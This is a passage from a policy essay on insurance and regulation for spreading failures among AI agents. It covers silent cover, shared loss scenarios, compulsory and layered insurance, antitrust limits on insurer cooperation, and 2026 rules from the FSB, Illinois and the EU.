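Those totals would show how fast the market is growing, but not where losses could accumulate. Ten insurers might each cover 40 of the 500 sellers on one marketplace. Each insurer's exposure would look modest, but together they would pay for 400 sellers' losses from one outbreak. A regulator can see this only if insurers also report which marketplaces and model providers their customers depend on.

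### A deadline for silent cover, and shared scenarios

Insurers can't report exposures they don't know they have. In 2019 Lloyd's told its insurers to make every policy state clearly whether it covered cyber losses, and phased in the requirement during 2020 and 2021. Trout and colleagues want Lloyd's and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British insurers, to set a deadline for insurers to do the same for AI.

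Insurers could most easily meet such a deadline by excluding AI, which would leave them with less reason to prevent its failures. Regulators could reduce this danger by also requiring insurers to offer AI cover. Congress similarly required insurers to offer terrorism cover in 2002, in return for federal help with the largest losses. However, insurers could comply with such a requirement by offering cover at a price that hardly anyone would pay.

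In a shared catastrophe scenario, every insurer calculates what it would lose in the same imaginary disaster, and a regulator adds up the results. The US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office already sets insurers a terrorism scenario each year, and Trout and colleagues suggest it choose one involving AI. They want each scenario to describe how losses would spread and to include estimates such as the 1-in-250-year loss. An insurer has a 0.4 per cent chance of exceeding that loss in any one year, or about 4 per cent over ten years.

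For contagion between agents, the insurers' answers would depend heavily on R, which nobody has measured. In the simple spread model, a large outbreak reaches 31 per cent of agents if R is 1.2 and 80 per cent if it is 2, so losses are more than two and a half times as large at the higher value. If all insurers assume the same R, the regulator can add up their answers, but those answers could all be wrong in the same direction. Regulators should therefore ask for results at several values of R.

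### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance would reach deployers who don't buy it voluntarily. Massachusetts made drivers carry liability insurance in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. A similar law for AI agents would make insurers gatekeepers, because a firm that no insurer would cover couldn't lawfully run an agent that deals with outsiders.

Some firms would break the law, but a control can work even if some agents lack it. The Insurance Research Council estimates that roughly one in seven American drivers is uninsured. If the same share of agents lacked a control, and the control blocked 80 per cent of incoming failures for the rest, large outbreaks would be impossible as long as R was below about 3.2 before the control was introduced.

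But compulsory liability insurance wouldn't help the haulier if courts don't hold the screw supplier responsible for the haulier's lost business. Lawmakers would have to change the liability rules too, or write the control into the insurance requirement. If no insurers were willing to sell the cover, the requirement would amount to a ban.

### Losses too large for private insurers

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers rushed to exclude terrorism from their policies. Airlines and developers could no longer meet the insurance requirements in their loans, which grounded aircraft and halted major building projects. Trout and colleagues fear that an AI catastrophe could lead insurers to withdraw cover in a similar way.

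Investors can take on some of this risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. These bonds are expensive for insurers because investors must put up the full amount in advance, and they provide only about 0.5 per cent of cyber insurance cover. That leaves the state to cover the very largest losses.

The Price-Anderson Act for American nuclear power divides losses into layers. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, and the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion. If an accident cost $20 billion, about $6.5 billion would remain. Trout and colleagues assign this last layer to the government, though the Act caps the industry's liability and leaves Congress to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

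The industry's layer matters most for shared protection because it gives each operator a stake in the others' safety. The operators of the roughly one hundred reactors could owe an average of $130 million per reactor for an accident at someone else's plant.

Sharing losses doesn't automatically lead firms to buy better protection. The earlier control costs 10 and saves its buyer 6 and others 20. If five firms share all their losses equally, a firm that buys the control gets only 5.2 of the total saving, down from 6. But if the five vote on a rule requiring the control, and the savings from each firm's control add up, each firm pays 10 and saves 26, so all five should vote for it. A shared layer therefore needs a binding rule and someone to check that members follow it. Five model providers could probably manage this, but it would be much harder for five thousand small deployers.

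A government that promises to cover extreme losses can require minimum controls, disclosure or regular payments in return. A government that makes no promise would probably still have to help after a disaster, but would have obtained nothing beforehand. Trout and colleagues report that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest profit. They describe the terrorism programme as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered scheme for AI now but introduce it in stages.

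### What rival insurers may agree on

Many of these instruments require competing insurers to cooperate, which competition law restricts. The law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on prices or terms, because customers could then no longer get a better deal elsewhere.

American insurers have more freedom to cooperate than most companies because the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts "the business of insurance" from federal antitrust law to the extent that states regulate it. Congress has since withdrawn most of this exemption from health insurers. Trout and colleagues conclude that the Act allows insurers to pool claims data.

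The exemption doesn't protect boycotts, coercion or intimidation. In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), nineteen states accused insurers and reinsurers of conspiring to make the Insurance Services Office cut back its standard liability policy, including its cover for pollution. The Supreme Court held that an agreement to do business only on certain terms isn't in itself a boycott, but becomes one if the parties also refuse unrelated business to force those terms on someone. Some of the accusations met this test, such as the claim that reinsurers had threatened to refuse all reinsurance to insurers that used the unwanted policy, even for risks insured on other forms. The case therefore went ahead, and the parties later settled.

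By this reasoning, ten insurers that agreed to sell AI cover only to firms with spending limits would probably not be engaging in a boycott. If they also refused to insure a firm's buildings and lorries until it set the limits, that probably would be a boycott. Even the first agreement carries some risk, because states have their own antitrust laws. An agreement that included auditors or AI companies might also fall outside "the business of insurance".

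The EU once had exemptions well suited to this purpose. Until 2010, insurers could jointly set rules for testing and approving security devices such as alarms, and until 2017 they could jointly compile statistics on losses. The European Commission let both lapse, so insurers now have to judge for themselves whether such cooperation is lawful. The Commission's general guidelines are favourable to standards that anyone can help to write, that are available on fair terms and that nobody has to follow. A minimum control fails the last condition if insurers agree to make it compulsory. The UK also has no special exemption for insurers and takes a broadly similar approach under its Competition Act 1998.

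Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that reinsurers, industry bodies and regulators organize this work. A reinsurer can set conditions for the insurers it covers because it is their supplier. But it has to decide on those conditions alone, since reinsurers compete with one another and several defendants in *Hartford Fire* were reinsurers. It also can't pass promises between insurers, because that could amount to an agreement among rivals. An industry body can publish model wording that each insurer is free to ignore.

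Only lawmakers and regulators can impose a minimum that no competitor may undercut. If insurers wouldn't require even multi-factor authentication while competition was fierce, voluntary policy wording seems unlikely to get a control adopted when it mainly protects strangers.

### Rules at the end of 2026

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, has come closest to addressing agents in general use. The consultation draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published in June, lists 12 voluntary practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms. They cover governance, testing, human oversight, cyber risk and dependence on outside suppliers, and the draft suggests stronger practices for large or highly connected firms. TechCentral (2026) reported that the draft also included human approval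 for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size, which is essentially the ten-tonne rule.

The FSB published its final version on 15 October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB now asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and instead warns that agents may interpret goals in unexpected ways. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the final text lists "disruption to connected systems" as a possible result of an agent's unpredictable behaviour.

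The FSB thus recognises that failures can spread between firms, but mostly asks each firm to manage its own risk. A bank that chooses its own approval threshold will consider what a mistake would cost the bank, and may set the threshold higher than is safe for the firms it deals with. National supervisors could correct this by setting a common threshold for payments between agents. The industry would probably resist. GFMA (2026), a trade association for global financial markets, has asked the FSB not to let its practices and case studies become prescriptive rules.

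Illinois has gone further with AI developers. Its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first American law to require independent audits of them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but only those with revenue above $500 million must be audited. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start in 2028. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to Carahsoft. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, so a report at the 72-hour limit could arrive after a similar attack had ended.

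The Illinois law can reduce harm to other firms when that harm starts with a developer. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a developer's safety framework must cover risks from its internal use of models, which is how the Hugging Face attack began. But the law doesn't apply to ordinary deployers, and it focuses on catastrophes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical to California's, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. If ten thousand firms each lost $50,000 through bad orders, their combined losses would fall below that threshold even if a court treated them as property damage from one incident.

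As drafted in 2025, California's SB 813 would have the state approve private organisations to certify AI systems, and a certificate would help a developer defend itself against claims for injury or property damage. AB 1405, another California bill drafted that year, would make AI auditors register with the state and give the public a way to report misconduct by them. Neither draft requires a test of whether failures spread between firms. SB 813 could encourage such testing if the state approved only certifiers that did it, and AB 1405 would make their results easier to trust.

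Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the EU's AI Act will require providers of those systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to property and major disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that buys steel wire is unlikely to count as high-risk, and the haulier's lost business probably wouldn't be a serious incident. Trout and colleagues say that much of the reported information will be available only to regulators, so insurers couldn't use it to set prices or controls.

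Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required European banks and insurers to report major technology incidents and keep a register of their technology suppliers. The register can reveal a common cause of failure, such as a cloud provider that many banks use, but it doesn't record whose agents a bank's own agents deal with.

*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three US regulators are asking banks about their use of advanced AI, including whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. It also reports that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The account relies on unnamed sources. Better recovery plans help a bank and its customers by limiting the damage from a failure, but they don't stop the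 bank's agents from passing the failure on. Supervisors could learn more about how failures spread if they compared the banks' answers and mapped the connections between the banks.

### Outdated rules and captured committees

A detailed rule can become obsolete before it takes effect. American federal regulations that rely on a private standard must name a particular edition, so a later edition doesn't apply until the agency amends its rule. If a standard for AI agents changed every quarter and the agency took two years to amend its rule, the law would be eight editions behind. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by setting the required result in law, such as a maximum rate at which an agent accepts malicious instructions, and leaving the tests to a body that updates them often. They could also give the rule an expiry date to force a review.

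CSIS argues for relying on insurers instead, on the grounds that insurance was the only regulator in cybersecurity that kept pace with the technology. But insurers took about twenty years to require multi-factor authentication widely, so it is easy to exaggerate their speed. CSIS also acknowledges that insurers aren't democratically accountable and needn't consider the public interest beyond their own losses. Martinez and Shalal (2026), in *IMF Chief*, report a compromise from Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund. She thinks governments are poorly placed to oversee such a fast-changing industry, and favours self-regulation with input from the countries with the largest AI sectors.

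Self-regulation lets companies write rules that favour their own products, as happened at NFPA itself. In 1980 its members voted on whether the electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires. Steel conduit producers recruited 230 people to join and vote against the proposal, which lost 394 to 390. The Supreme Court upheld an antitrust judgment against one of the producers in 1988, but by then the maker of the plastic conduit had lost years of sales.

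A committee on AI agents would face the same temptation. A company that sells filters would gain from a rule requiring filters, even if a simple spending limit worked better. The responses the FSB (2026) published include ones from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains a standard that insurers might require, and from an American insurers' association. Both have useful knowledge and a right to take part, but deployers and people with no stake in the products should have enough votes to reject a control that hasn't passed an independent test.

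### Small firms and agents abroad

Small deployers could avoid much of the cost if marketplaces supplied the controls. A marketplace with 2,000 members that spent $200,000 a year on a filter and an order check would need to charge each member $100 a year. Every member would then rely on the same software, so the marketplace would have to introduce updates in stages. Firms that run agents outside any marketplace wouldn't get this help, but a law could exempt the smallest of them from everything except cheap limits on what their agents may spend or send.

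Controls are harder to enforce on agents in other countries, but governments have used insurance to enforce rules abroad before. In 2012 the United States and its European allies stopped most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian oil by cutting off their liability insurance. According to CSIS, nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so a ship without it had almost nowhere to unload. Marketplaces, payment companies and cloud providers could similarly refuse foreign agents that lack a minimum control.

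Some agents won't need any of them. On the open web, an agent can post a false price or a malicious instruction without asking anyone for access. A firm whose agents read such material still needs its own filters and limits.
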